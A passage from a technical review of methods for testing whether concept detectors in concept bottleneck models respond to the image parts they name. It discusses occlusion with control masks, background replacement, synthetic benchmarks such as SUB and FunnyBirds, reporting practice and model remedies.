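| Local model | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

Blurring the part a concept describes hardly changed the CEM's concept scores, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them by nearly as much. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The CEM's class predictor uses its internal vectors, so a user reading the displayed probabilities would not see why the species had changed. The team reports species changes only for blurs of the described part, so it is unclear how many would have occurred with a blur of the same size elsewhere.

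The local model responded much more strongly, but not always to the right part. An unrelated mask lowered its scores by about 0.28 (the target drop minus the contrast), almost two-thirds as much as the target mask did. The target drop also varied greatly between parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135. This agrees with the localisation test, in which the detectors for body, wing and tail concepts mostly responded to the head. The 29.1% in the last column is hard to interpret, because the team never trained this model's own class layer and elsewhere used a separate probe to predict the species.

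#### Why 0.437 and 0.034 are not comparable

The local model's scores are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1, while the CEM's are probabilities from 0 to 1. Halving 0.437 would adjust for the wider range but wouldn't make the scores comparable, because probabilities change very little near 0 and 1. If a detector's raw output falls from 8 to 5, its probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993. The CEM's internal response may therefore have been stronger than its probabilities suggest. The models also differed in backbone, image cropping and the image-concept pairs used to test them. For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues compare masks only within each model.

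Such comparisons would be easier if papers reported the change in the raw output, or the share of predictions that switch from "present" to "absent". But for someone who sees only the displayed probability, the CEM's small drop is the relevant result.

The blur is another reason for caution. Many CUB concepts are colours, which can survive blurring, so a model that does detect a colour in the right part of the image could appear insensitive to that part. The published averages combine colours with shapes and patterns, so they don't show how often this happened.

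### Deletion without a control

Jeon and colleagues tested label-free CBMs by setting every pixel in a part's box to zero. They used concepts that GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judged to be present in the image. The table gives the average fall in the concept score on four datasets:

| Model | CUB | Animals | Cars | Skin disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.164 |
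| VLG-CBM | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.104 |
| Their model | 0.177 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.273 |

Deleting concepts from CUB images left their scores at 87% of the original value in the label-free CBM, 90% in VLG-CBM and 79% in the new model. Together with the drops in the table, these percentages imply that the new model's average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.68, so it would still have predicted most of the deleted concepts as present.

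The new model had the largest fall on every dataset, which Jeon's team takes as evidence that it relies more on the right region. But they report no control mask, so the model may just be more sensitive to black boxes. Testing with a box of the same size elsewhere in each image would settle this. Black is also a poor choice of fill for concepts such as "black beak".

### Changes that should leave the score alone

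The complementary test keeps the object and changes the rest of the image. Huang, Lai and Yue masked the background in images from CUB, AwA2 (photographs of animals) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). For a standard CBM on CUB, concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3% and task accuracy from 65.3% to 36.0%. The pattern was similar on the other datasets and for CEMs.

With 112 concepts, the fall in concept accuracy means about six more wrong answers per image, on top of about ten. Those extra errors could be enough to change the predicted species, so they could explain the collapse in task accuracy even if the model doesn't bypass the concepts. Each result comes from one training run, and without a control mask it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from removing the background and how much from the strange appearance of the masked image.

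#### Augmentation robustness

For linear probes, *Probing the Probes* measures stability under four changes that should not affect whether an object is present: flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise and replacing the background. Let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between the network's activations for image $i$ before and after the change. The augmentation robustness is

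$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the change in activations is always perpendicular to the CAV, so that the score stays the same, and 0 if the change lies entirely along the CAV.

Every probe had a robustness score between 0.91 and 1.00 on all four changes, but accuracy on images with random backgrounds was only 54% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The high robustness scores are misleading because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The layer in this experiment normally outputs about 100,000 numbers per image, and a random vector in that space has an expected robustness of about 0.997. The ordinary classifier probe scored 0.938 for replaced backgrounds, so its direction lined up with the background change about 25 times as closely as a random one would.

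A useful report would therefore include the result for random vectors and the actual change in the probe's score. The transformation must also suit the concept, since removing colour from an image also removes "yellow". The paper warns that the measure loses its diagnostic value if the probe was trained on images altered in the same way.

#### A guarantee that hidden patches have no effect

Parveen and Zia built a model for lung scans in which some changes to the image provably can't affect the concept scores. A gate inside the network closes some of the image's 64 patches, and the concept detectors receive nothing from the closed ones. The researchers kept the gate's choice fixed and replaced the closed patches with extreme noise or with air. The concept scores didn't change in any of 15 trained models. When the researchers removed a necessary part of the mechanism, the raw concept outputs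 changed by more than 5.

The guarantee holds only while the gate's selection stays fixed. In an earlier version of the model, the gate reopened every closed patch when it was rerun with those patches filled with air. The guarantee also doesn't show that the open patches contain the right evidence. A model trained on shuffled concept and diagnosis labels selected almost the same patches as the one trained on the real labels, because both had learned patch selection from outlines of the nodules.

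### Masked images are unnatural

Training images don't normally show birds with black discs over their bellies. A score might change because the disc itself disrupts the network's processing, or stay the same because the network responds unpredictably to such an image. A control mask that places a similar disc elsewhere helps with the first problem, but it doesn't establish how the network would respond to a natural photograph with the belly out of sight.

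Some researchers measure how unusual the altered images are. *OCCAM* (2026) removes concept regions to see how the class score changes. It compares the altered images with the originals using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features, with 0 meaning no measured difference. The distances were 0.76 and 1.20 on its two datasets, which the paper considers negligible. The distance between whole sets can be low even when some individual images are very unusual inputs for the detector.

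Another remedy is to hide the same regions in the training images and train a new model on them, so that masked images are familiar to it. Parveen and Zia did this with a plain classifier for malignant nodules. Removing the 16 patches that the gate ranked highest lowered its AUC-ROC from 0.874 to 0.721, compared with 0.827 for 16 random patches. Removing the central 16 patches lowered it further, to 0.647, because the nodule was in the middle of each scan.

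However, a test with retraining measures how much useful information the rest of the image contains, and the retrained model may use different evidence from the original. If a "yellow crown" detector retrained on birds with hidden crowns were still 95% accurate, the crown would be unnecessary for matching the labels, but the original detector might still have used it.

The last option avoids masks by comparing natural photographs of the same class with and without the concept, so recognising the class cannot help the model tell them apart. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* did this for CLIP's similarity scores on CUB and on MonumAI, a set of photographs of monuments. Within a class, the average scores were almost identical whether or not the concept was present. CLIP gave the higher score to the image without the concept in 40–50% of comparisons, compared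 with 50% expected from random guessing.

This comparison requires instance-level labels. On CUB, the workers' mistakes put some photographs in the wrong group, which makes any detector look less sensitive than it is. The two groups may also differ in pose or lighting. Checking a few hundred pairs by hand would address the labeling mistakes, and matching photographs by pose would reduce the differences between the groups.

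## Testing concepts in unfamiliar combinations and backgrounds

If a blue jay is shown with a yellow crown, a detector that responds to yellow crowns will say the crown is yellow, while one that recognises yellow-crowned species will say it isn't. Unlike a masked image, this image shows the whole bird, so a detector can't fail merely because the evidence is missing. But the test only rules out proxies that would give the wrong answer on this image. A detector that responded to yellow anywhere on the head would also pass.

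Researchers can get images of a concept without the things that usually appear with it by selecting real photographs of unusual combinations, pasting objects onto new backgrounds, or generating new pictures.

### Real photographs

Heidemann and colleagues found, when they studied correlated concepts, that few datasets contain enough photographs of rare combinations. An alternative is to make a combination unfamiliar by leaving it out of training. In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) did this with photographs of traffic signs. They described each sign by its shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text, which gave 244 combinations. They held out 49 combinations at a time and ensured that each individual feature still appeared in training on other signs.

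A CBM that predicted all five properties from the whole sign identified the pictogram correctly on 98% of signs with familiar combinations, but on only 30% of signs with unfamiliar ones. Of its wrong pictogram predictions, 84% were pictograms that occur with the same frame in the training data, compared with the 18% expected from the pictograms' frequencies. The CBM was evidently using the frame as a proxy for the pictogram.

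Holding out a sign also removes training examples of its pictogram, and this rarity explains part of the drop. A second model, whose pictogram detector received only the middle of the sign, was right on 38% of the unfamiliar signs. Its predictions were wrong 26% of the time for pictograms with more than 259 training examples, and 67–77% of the time for rarer ones. A useful control would remove the same number of examples of a pictogram but keep the tested combination in training.

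### New backgrounds

*Probing the Probes* defines *hard accuracy* as a probe's accuracy on test images with random backgrounds. The researchers replaced everything outside the object's outline with part of an image that didn't contain the object. A "horse" probe that relies on pasture should fail on these images.

On the hard test, the accuracy of ordinary classifier probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Mask-trained probes, which are trained to reproduce the object's outline, fell from 63% to 59%. The ordinary probes therefore lost about five-sixths of their advantage over guessing, and the mask-trained probes lost about a third. Using the same weights at every position in the image raised accuracy on the hard test slightly, to 57% for ordinary probes and 61% for mask-trained probes.

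Pasting itself may account for some of the drop in accuracy, because it leaves sharp edges and mismatched lighting that may make the network process the image abnormally, whatever the probe relies on. The results don't separate this effect from that of removing the background cue. Pasting each horse into a different photograph of a pasture could separate them, because it adds the same kind of edges but keeps the cue. If accuracy recovered, the missing pasture would be the main cause of the drop.

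But pasting artefacts can't easily explain why mask-trained probes overtook ordinary ones. Both received the same activations from the same network, so the artefacts would have to harm ordinary probes much more than mask-trained ones. I think this reversal is better evidence of reliance on backgrounds than the fall to 55%.

Low hard accuracy also doesn't show that a probe has failed to learn the object. These probes add up contributions from the whole image, and some objects cover as little as 1% of it, so a random background can outweigh a correct response to the object. Reporting accuracy separately for images with and without the object would also help. If a probe stayed 83% accurate on images without the object, an overall accuracy of 55% would mean that it detected the object in only 27% of the images that contain it.

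### How SUB replaces one attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) changes the bird rather than the background. The benchmark contains 38,400 generated images of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a cardinal with a needle-shaped bill. The birds resemble those in CUB, so researchers can test existing CUB models without retraining them.

The team generated the images with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, following a text prompt. FLUX often ignores unusual requests. When the team asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. Their solution, tied diffusion guidance, generates two images together:

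1. Write one prompt for the species with the new attribute and another for a guide bird that has the attribute naturally. For a colour, the guide can be any bird. For a spotted breast, it is a brown thrasher.
2. Start both images from the same noise, and at each step let the model predict the noise to remove from each.
3. Compare the two predictions element by element. Where they are most similar, replace both with their average. Elsewhere, leave them alone.
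4. Reduce the share of averaged elements as the images take shape, and discard the guide image at the end.

The averaged share $\eta$ depends on time $t$, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). It is 1 before $t_{\max}$ and 0 after $t_{\min}$, and in between it is

$$\eta(t) = \left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{10}.$$

For colours and shapes, $t_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $t_{\min}$ is 0.2, so the share is 21% at $t = 0.8$ and 0.1% at $t = 0.55$. The guide therefore has most of its influence near the start. The team kept the images fully tied until $t = 0.6$ for patterns, which are harder to change.

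#### Filtering by software and people

The team spent most of its effort discarding images. It first generated 20 pictures of every CUB species and kept the 33 species that a bird classifier recognised in all 20. It then tested InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, on CUB and kept the 45 attributes that the model identified with at least 90% accuracy.

This gave 1,485 pairs of species and attribute, with 500 generated images for each. The team used InternVL to check whether the new attribute was present, and kept the 50 images per pair on which the model was correct and most confident. They dropped any pair with fewer than 50 correct images, which left 831 pairs.

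Four volunteers then checked 40 images per attribute. The team removed attributes that the volunteers found clearly present in fewer than 90% of images. It also removed pairs in which too much besides the attribute had changed or the species already had the attribute. The final 768 pairs, with 50 images each, make up the 38,400 images.

Descriptions of SUB give different attribute counts, mostly because of the filtering. Bader and colleagues' abstract gives the 45 candidate attributes, while another version of the *SUB* abstract gives the 32 that passed the checks. The CBM scores use only the 17 of these that are among the 112 concepts CBMs usually learn. One passage in the paper gives 33 instead of 32, which may not be an error, because Ngo and colleagues, who later used the images, also count 33.

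The images don't always show the original species with a single change. People recognised the species in more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species, but in more than 90% of the images for only ten. Bader and colleagues accept this because they mainly wanted to show attributes in new combinations.

### Results on SUB

SUB's two scores are the share of images in which a model detects the new attribute and the share in which it correctly predicts that the old one is absent. The "new minus old" column below, which is not in the published results, is the share of images in which the model predicted the new attribute minus the share in which it predicted the old one. "Soft" labels record the annotators' confidence instead of a yes or no.

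| Model | Training labels | Detects new | Drops old | New minus old | CUB accuracy, SUB's concepts | CUB accuracy, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | −7.6 | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | −11.7 | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| One network per concept | Class-level | 0.4% | 100.0% | +0.4 | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | +32.9 | 77.9% | 81.3% |
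| Independent CBM | Class-level, soft | 12.9% | 94.0% | +6.9 | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level, soft | 5.8% | 94.0% | −0.2 | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| Independent CBM | Instance-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | +6.4 | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM | Instance-level | 27.1% | 67.1% | −5.8 | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Independent CBM | Instance-level, soft | 11.2% | 91.6% | +2.8 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Joint CBM | Instance-level, soft | 6.1% | 92.4% | −1.5 | 74.9% | 75.8% |
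| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | +90.8 | 79.4% | 82.5% |

(The paper's text describes the model that scored 11.2% as trained on class-level labels, but its table marks the labels as instance-level.)

Bader and colleagues contrast the high accuracies on CUB with the best score for detecting new attributes, 45.7%, but these figures come from different models. The CEM that scored 45.7% was only 81.3% accurate on CUB, while the CBMs with about 97% accuracy on CUB detected 34% to 41% of the new attributes.

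The team tested vision-language models differently. Each model chose the best-matching attribute from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none":

| Model | Detects new | Drops old | New minus old | CUB accuracy, SUB's concepts | CUB accuracy, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 39.2% | 73.1% | +12.3 | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 45.5% | 73.2% | +18.7 | 78.6% | 80.1% |
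| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2% | 77.5% | +22.7 | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7% | 81.7% | +27.4 | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0% | 76.6% | +16.6 | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 77.6% | +24.4 | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| People | 92.4% | 97.3% | +89.7 | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| Random choice | 9.3% | 90.7% | 0 | 73.3% | 74.6% |

All six models detected the new attribute far more often than chance, but they also chose the old one two to three times as often as chance. The gap between these models and people is easier to interpret than the gap between CBMs and people, because people always chose from a list of options, while CBMs gave a separate yes or no for each concept.

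### What "below chance" means

Bader and colleagues point out that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected by chance. But every image used for this score shows the attribute, so the score depends heavily on how readily a detector predicts "present", ranging from 0% if it never does to 100% if it always does. The model with one network per concept is near the 0% end. Its 79.4% on CUB is also about what always predicting "absent" might get, so its failure on SUB is weak evidence about how it handles unfamiliar combinations.

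A detector that flips a coin would score 50%. The usual CUB concepts are present in at most about a quarter of image-concept pairs, and a detector that guessed "present" that often would score about 25%. A score of 40.8% is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing.

Subtracting the rate at which a model predicts the old attribute from the rate at which it predicts the new one gives a fairer comparison. A model whose predictions don't depend on the image scores zero if it predicts both attributes equally often. By this measure, the CEM clearly responds to the change. The two ordinary CBMs trained on class-level labels score below zero because they predicted the old attribute, which was no longer there, more often than the new one. These results support the team's conclusion better than the comparison with 50% does. However, the measure still compares two different detectors, and one of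 them may be more likely to predict "present" on any image.

The team conclude that the models infer concepts from the predicted class. If a model did only this and always recognised the original species, it would predict the old attribute in every image and never the new one. No model came close to that. But recognising species could also explain some of the successes. Adding a hummingbird's bill to a blue jay may make the whole picture look more like a hummingbird, so a detector could predict "needle-shaped bill" without relying on the bill.

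SUB already contains images for a better test. One could test a "black crown" detector by comparing cardinals with black crowns to cardinals with a change elsewhere, such as white wings. The AUC-ROC between these two groups wouldn't depend on how readily the detector predicts "present". Both groups would also be synthetic, which would remove much of the generator's effect on the result.

### Could the synthetic images be at fault?

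The human results show that the new attributes are visible, and the filtering favoured images in which they are obvious. The bird classifier's perfect results on the 33 species show that a network trained on CUB can recognise FLUX's birds, although the team chose those species because the classifier got them all right. None of these checks measures how well a CBM predicts concepts on generated birds without a substitution. If it were only 60% accurate on ordinary generated blue jays, the unfamiliar combination couldn't be the main reason for its failure on the altered ones.

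Ngo and colleagues used SUB again in 2026 and added a baseline of real photographs. For each image, they checked whether a model ranked the new value of an attribute above the value typical of the species. They compared three models. The isolated readers are separate networks for five body regions, each given only a crop of its region. The joint reader is one network that takes an image of the whole bird. APN-lite matches learned attribute prototypes to parts of the image.

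| Model | Ranks new value higher, SUB | Same, real photographs | Difference | Detects new | Drops old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated readers | 55.9% | 13.9% | 42.0 | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Joint reader | 44.4% | 15.8% | 28.6 | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| APN-lite | 60.1% | 31.6% | 28.5 | 35.6% | 76.5% |

APN-lite has the best scores on SUB, but it also often ranked the "new" value higher on real photographs, where the bird usually has its typical colours. This is clearest for eye colour, where it ranked the new colour higher in 77.5% of SUB images and 65.8% of real ones. Much of its apparent success therefore came from a fixed bias toward the new colour. Subtracting the real-photograph baseline brings APN-lite level with the joint reader.

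This baseline doesn't rule out an effect of the generator. If synthetic images only made the rankings more random, every share would move toward 50%. That could explain the joint reader's rise from 15.8% to 44.4%, but not the results above 50%.

The type of label also seems to matter. With instance-level labels, the share rose to 62.8% for the isolated readers and 52.3% for the joint reader. In Bader and colleagues' results, switching from class-level to instance-level yes-or-no labels lowered detection of the new attribute but improved "new minus old" by 14 points for the independent CBM and 6 for the joint one. The two experiments therefore agree more than they appear to from the detection score alone.

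Editing real photographs and comparing each one with its original can also reduce the generator's effect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) introduced synCUB, a set of such pairs based on SUB's 33 species. Its 2,933 final pairs came from 3,063 generated ones, and an automatic check flagged 54% for manual review. The edited image is still partly synthetic, so an edit that leaves the concept unchanged would be a useful control.

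### Rendered images with known concepts

Rendering software can draw familiar and unfamiliar combinations in the same style, a control that SUB lacks. FunnyBirds is a set of rendered imaginary birds in 50 classes. Each class is a different combination of five parts, and each part has three to nine variants. Ngo and colleagues held out ten classes, but every part variant still appeared in the training classes.

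On familiar classes, a joint CBM identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy. On the held-out classes, its accuracy was 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. Separate networks that each saw only a crop of one part were at least 98% accurate. Image style can't explain the CBM's failures, since it is the same in both sets of classes.

To find out whether it was inferring one part from another, the researchers hid part $i$ and watched its predictions for part $j$. Let $m$ be the variant of $j$ that most often accompanies the bird's variant of $i$ in training. On images where $m$ is the wrong answer, the effect of seeing $i$ is

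$$P(\text{model predicts } m \mid i \text{ visible}) - P(\text{model predicts } m \mid i \text{ hidden}).$$

It averaged 0.055 for the joint CBM and about zero for the networks that saw crops. The CBM therefore used other parts, but an effect of 5.5 percentage points is small compared with the fall in tail accuracy. The CBM may have relied on combinations of several parts, which hiding one part at a time wouldn't fully reveal.

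Labels for invisible parts were another cause. FunnyBirds removes parts from 41% of its training images, but standard training labels each image with its class's full list of parts, much like CUB's class-level labels. The researchers retrained the models on visible parts only and ignored predictions for parts that a separate localiser couldn't find. They counted how often a model was wrong when its predicted parts matched exactly one class. For the joint CBM, this error rate on held-out classes fell from 93% to 60%. For separate networks that each saw the whole image, it fell from 33% to 5.6%.

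#### Robots and Sudoku boards

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces two benchmarks with even more control over the images. One contains 7,680 fictional robots with nine body parts. Their feet come in ten types, each either pointy or flat. The researchers trained models on six of the foot types and tested them on all ten.

They then used probes to look for foot shape in the vectors of a CEM whose concept list covered only the six familiar types. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat versions of those feet with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors contained the information, but probes trained on familiar feet couldn't reliably detect it. A detector can therefore fail on an unfamiliar example even when the network has encoded the relevant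 property.

The other benchmark has 27 concepts, each recording whether a particular row, column or block of a Sudoku board contains every digit once. Swapping two digits in a column of a valid board breaks two rows but leaves the column valid, so researchers know which scores should change. Skirzyński and colleagues used the boards to study how much work a model could automate, but these swaps would also make a good test of grounding.

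Such datasets have exact labels, as Elements does, and researchers can create any combination they need. But they have to train new models, so the results don't directly test a detector already trained on CUB. Rendered parts also lack ambiguous boundaries like the one between "red" and "rufous". Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracy on their benchmarks may overestimate performance on real data, but they expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. The difference can be large. When Ngo and colleagues restricted what each detector saw, accuracy was at least 98% on unfamiliar FunnyBirds classes but only 38% on the pictograms of unfamiliar traffic signs.

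## Choosing tests, reading conflicting results and responding to failure

Someone who only wants the name of the bird needs to test only task accuracy. Showing users concept scores or letting them correct the scores involves further claims, each of which needs its own test. Standard software doesn't include all of these tests. PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a tutorial for a library of concept-based models, measures concept and task performance, the effect of corrections, and how close a CBM comes to a network without concepts. None of these measures shows what a detector responds to in the image.

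| Claim about the detector | Test | Annotation needed | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the labels | AUC-ROC, compared with a species lookup and with correlated concepts | Concept labels, ideally for each image | Any proxy that the controls don't use |
| It carries no extra information about other concepts | OIS, with the matrix of signed differences | Concept labels | Reliance on the wrong region, or on a concept that nearly always has the same label |
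| It carries no extra information about the class | Probes on the scores, detector swaps | Class and concept labels | A species lookup, or a proxy that all the models share |
| Its evidence lies in the right place | Localisation score, compared with a fixed map | Part points, boxes or outlines | Errors in the map, or the wrong property of the right part |
| It needs the named part | Occlusion with control masks | Part locations | The wrong property of that part |
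| It ignores the background | New backgrounds | Object outlines | Proxies elsewhere on the object |
| It responds to the property itself | Images that differ only in that property | Edited or rendered pairs that people have checked | Anything else the edit changed |
| The class decision uses its score | Changing the score and rerunning the class predictor | Concept and class labels | Where the original score came from |

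### An order of work

Cheap tests should come first, along with any test whose failure would make later results meaningless. There is little point in mapping the evidence behind a detector that barely beats guessing. For a dataset with part annotations, a sensible order is:

1. Check a sample of labels by hand, and count how often each pair of concepts occurs separately.
2. Compare each detector's AUC-ROC with that of a species lookup built on the same backbone.
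3. Hide the named part, using random and unrelated masks as controls.
4. Map the evidence for detectors that fail step 3, to find out what else to hide.
5. For detectors that pass step 3, change the property and leave the part in place, for example by recolouring the crown.
6. If people will correct the scores, measure purity and class information too.

Occlusion comes before localisation because a localisation map can be inaccurate about what the detector uses. Looking at the highest-scoring image patches also helps. Saralajew and colleagues displayed the top five patches for concepts such as "hooked bill" and "yellow wing". They found that detectors trained on class-level labels reused the same distinctive regions across concepts, while those trained on instance-level labels used regions more specific to each concept.

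Steps 1, 2 and 6 are still possible when a dataset has concept labels but no part locations. If the labels are instance-level, one can also compare photographs of the same species with and without the concept. Sliding a grey square across the image and recording the score at each position shows which areas affect the score, and a person can judge whether they are the right ones. Marking one part by hand in 100 images is also practical, and is enough to estimate a hit rate to within about ten percentage points.

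When there are no concept labels, the first step is to label some images. Fifty images with the concept and fifty without are enough for a rough estimate of AUC-ROC. An estimate of 0.80, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.89. That is precise enough to detect a useless surrogate labeller, but not to choose between two good ones. The same images can also be used for occlusion and recolouring tests. Task accuracy can't replace the labels and tests, because random concept directions can give the same accuracy.

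### An invented detector with conflicting results

Suppose a CBM trained on CUB's class-level labels has a "yellow crown" detector with 97% concept accuracy. The model's OIS is 0.04, and the detector's Grad-CAM map peaks within 34 pixels of the crown in 80% of images. But blurring the crown lowers the detector's average probability only from 0.97 to 0.95, and blurring an equal area of the tail instead lowers it to 0.96.

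Controls make the three good results less impressive. If 6% of the test images have the label, always answering "absent" is 94% accurate, and suppose a species lookup also reaches 97%. The OIS covers 112 concepts, so one bad detector hardly affects it, and "yellow forehead" nearly always has the same label as "yellow crown". A map that always peaked at the eye might be close enough to the crown in 76% of images. None of this shows that the detector is ungrounded, however, and its weak response to the blur has several possible explanations:

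- The raw output fell a lot, but the probability was too close to 1 to show it.
- The blurred crown was still yellow.
- The crown is enough on its own, but so is the face of a yellow-crowned species.
- The detector recognises the species by its face and doesn't use the crown.
- The map is wrong, and the evidence is on the body.
- The network responds unpredictably to altered images.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider the last problem, together with the difficulty of choosing a fill, serious enough to avoid deletion tests altogether. I think deletion is still useful with controls and a second kind of test. These are the invented detector's average raw outputs after some further changes, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%:

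| Change to the image | Average raw output |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| Crown blurred | 3.0 |
| Equal area of the tail blurred | 3.1 |
| Crown filled with grey | 2.9 |
| Whole head except the crown filled with grey | 0.4 |
| Equally large area of the body filled with grey | 3.0 |
| Crown recoloured grey | 3.3 |
| Crown recoloured a slightly different yellow | 3.4 |

The raw output also falls only slightly when the crown is blurred, so we didn't miss a large response by looking at the probability. The grey fill removes the yellow and makes little difference. The output drops to 0.4 when the crown is visible but the rest of the head is hidden, so the crown isn't enough on its own. Hiding an equal area of the body has little effect, which suggests that the main evidence is on the head.

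Two explanations remain: the detector may recognise the face, or it may respond unpredictably to masks. Recolouring the crown can distinguish between them because the result still looks like an ordinary bird. If the detector used crown colour, its output should fall sharply, but it falls by only 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the control edit. The detector therefore seems to use the rest of the head to recognise species that usually have yellow crowns. If recolouring had pushed the output below 0, the masks would more likely have caused the weak response to masking. Either conclusion depends on people confirming that the recoloured crowns look grey.

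Face recognition also explains the earlier results. The species' typical answer matches a class-level label and carries no more information about other concepts than the label does. The map peaks near the crown because the face is next to it.

### What to report

A report should give each concept's result, number of positive images and controls. An average can hide a "yellow belly" detector that responds to the head if it also includes a good "black beak" detector. Testing many concepts also produces false passes. With 112 concepts and a 5% significance threshold, five or six would pass on average even if no detector responded to its concept.

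The PyC Team tutorial shows why the control matters. Its task score fell slightly, from 0.9467 with no corrections to 0.9431 with two concepts corrected. Yet the tutorial reports an average score of 0.9455 over several sets of corrections and concludes that corrections improve the model.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) report their controls and failures in unusual detail in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They studied which concepts affect classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in magnified photographs of skin. They trained a diffusion model to generate such images, increased one of seven concepts at a time in the images, and measured the change in each classifier's output. They checked the method on positive controls, classifiers trained to detect a single known concept. They wrote each pass rule into the code before the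 run that tested it, and report that the method failed the first rule.

The control for "blue-whitish veil", a hazy area over a lesion, had caused the failure. The team had trained it to separate the images with the highest and lowest veil scores, but only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the control had mostly learned other concepts. The team then paired images that differed in the target concept but were similar in the other six. With these matched controls, which covered four concepts, the method found the target in all 16 cases and TCAV found it in 11. TCAV had also passed the faulty veil control, because its example images came from the same labels.

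The team also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses. A significance test still found 13% of their responses significantly positive, because it treated one model's results on many images as independent evidence about how such models behave. Among the classifiers trained on real diagnoses, the effect of pigmentation varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.73. The typical 95% interval for a single model was ±0.72, so an interval that also included variation between training runs would be about twice as wide.

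Results for a concept detector should include an interval over test images and, separately, the spread over several retrained models. The pass rule should be specific and fixed before anyone sees the results. For example, it might require that masking the crown lower the raw output by at least 1 more than masking the tail does, in at least four of five training runs.

### Remedies and how much they helped

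The right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the labels mark hidden parts as present, annotators can relabel the images individually. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the training set needs more images that show only one. When neither is practical, developers can remove the concept or give it an accurate name, such as "species usually has a yellow crown".

Researchers have also changed the models. In this table, "before" is the standard version in the same study:

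| Remedy | Main score, before and after | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part prototypes | Concept trustworthiness: 18.9% to 40.7% | No occlusion comparison with a standard CBM |
| Part prototypes with three added modules | Concept trustworthiness: 18.9% to 59.1% | Hiding the part lowers concept accuracy more than without the modules |
| Locality-aware CBM | Overlap with the part's box: 28.3% to 29.7% | Share of the score left after deleting the part: 87% to 79%, with no control mask |
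| Information penalty, hard joint CBM | OIS: 4.3% to 2.6% | Correction tests, but no test of location |
| Probe with the same weights everywhere | Segmentation score: 0.161 to 0.186 | Hard accuracy: 55% to 57% |
| Mask-trained probe | Segmentation score: 0.161 to 0.231 | Hard accuracy: 55% to 59% |
| Average of ordinary and mask-trained probes, same weights everywhere | Segmentation score: 0.161 to 0.205 | Hard accuracy: 55% to 59% |
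| Removing the false-positive direction | None published | Example pictures |

#### Part prototypes and locality training

The figures for part prototypes are averages over the eight backbones that Huang and colleagues tested. Replacing average pooling with prototypes raised the score by 21.8 points. The three modules, added one after another, contributed as follows:

- Cross-layer alignment added 4.5 points. It makes the similarities between regions in the last layer resemble those in an earlier layer, which is closer to the pixels.
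- Prediction alignment added 10.1 points. It pulls together the maps of concepts that share a body part and pushes other maps apart.
- Cross-image alignment added 3.8 points. It trains the feature grid to flip or rotate when the image does.

More than half of the modules' gain therefore came from the module that trains the maps used for scoring. That module uses information about which concepts share a part, but not about where the part is, so it could have moved all the belly maps to the wing. The higher score shows that the maps usually moved to the right place. Only the occlusion result is evidence about the concept scores themselves, and that test had no control mask.

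The Locality-aware CBM of Jeon and colleagues has the same two weaknesses: its training shapes the maps, and its deletion test lacks a control.

#### Penalising extra information

OIS is a fair check on the information penalty of Galliamov and colleagues because the penalty doesn't optimise OIS directly. The penalty clearly lowered OIS for a jointly trained hard CBM but barely lowered it for an independently trained one (3.8% to 3.7%). This makes sense if joint training was the main source of the extra information.

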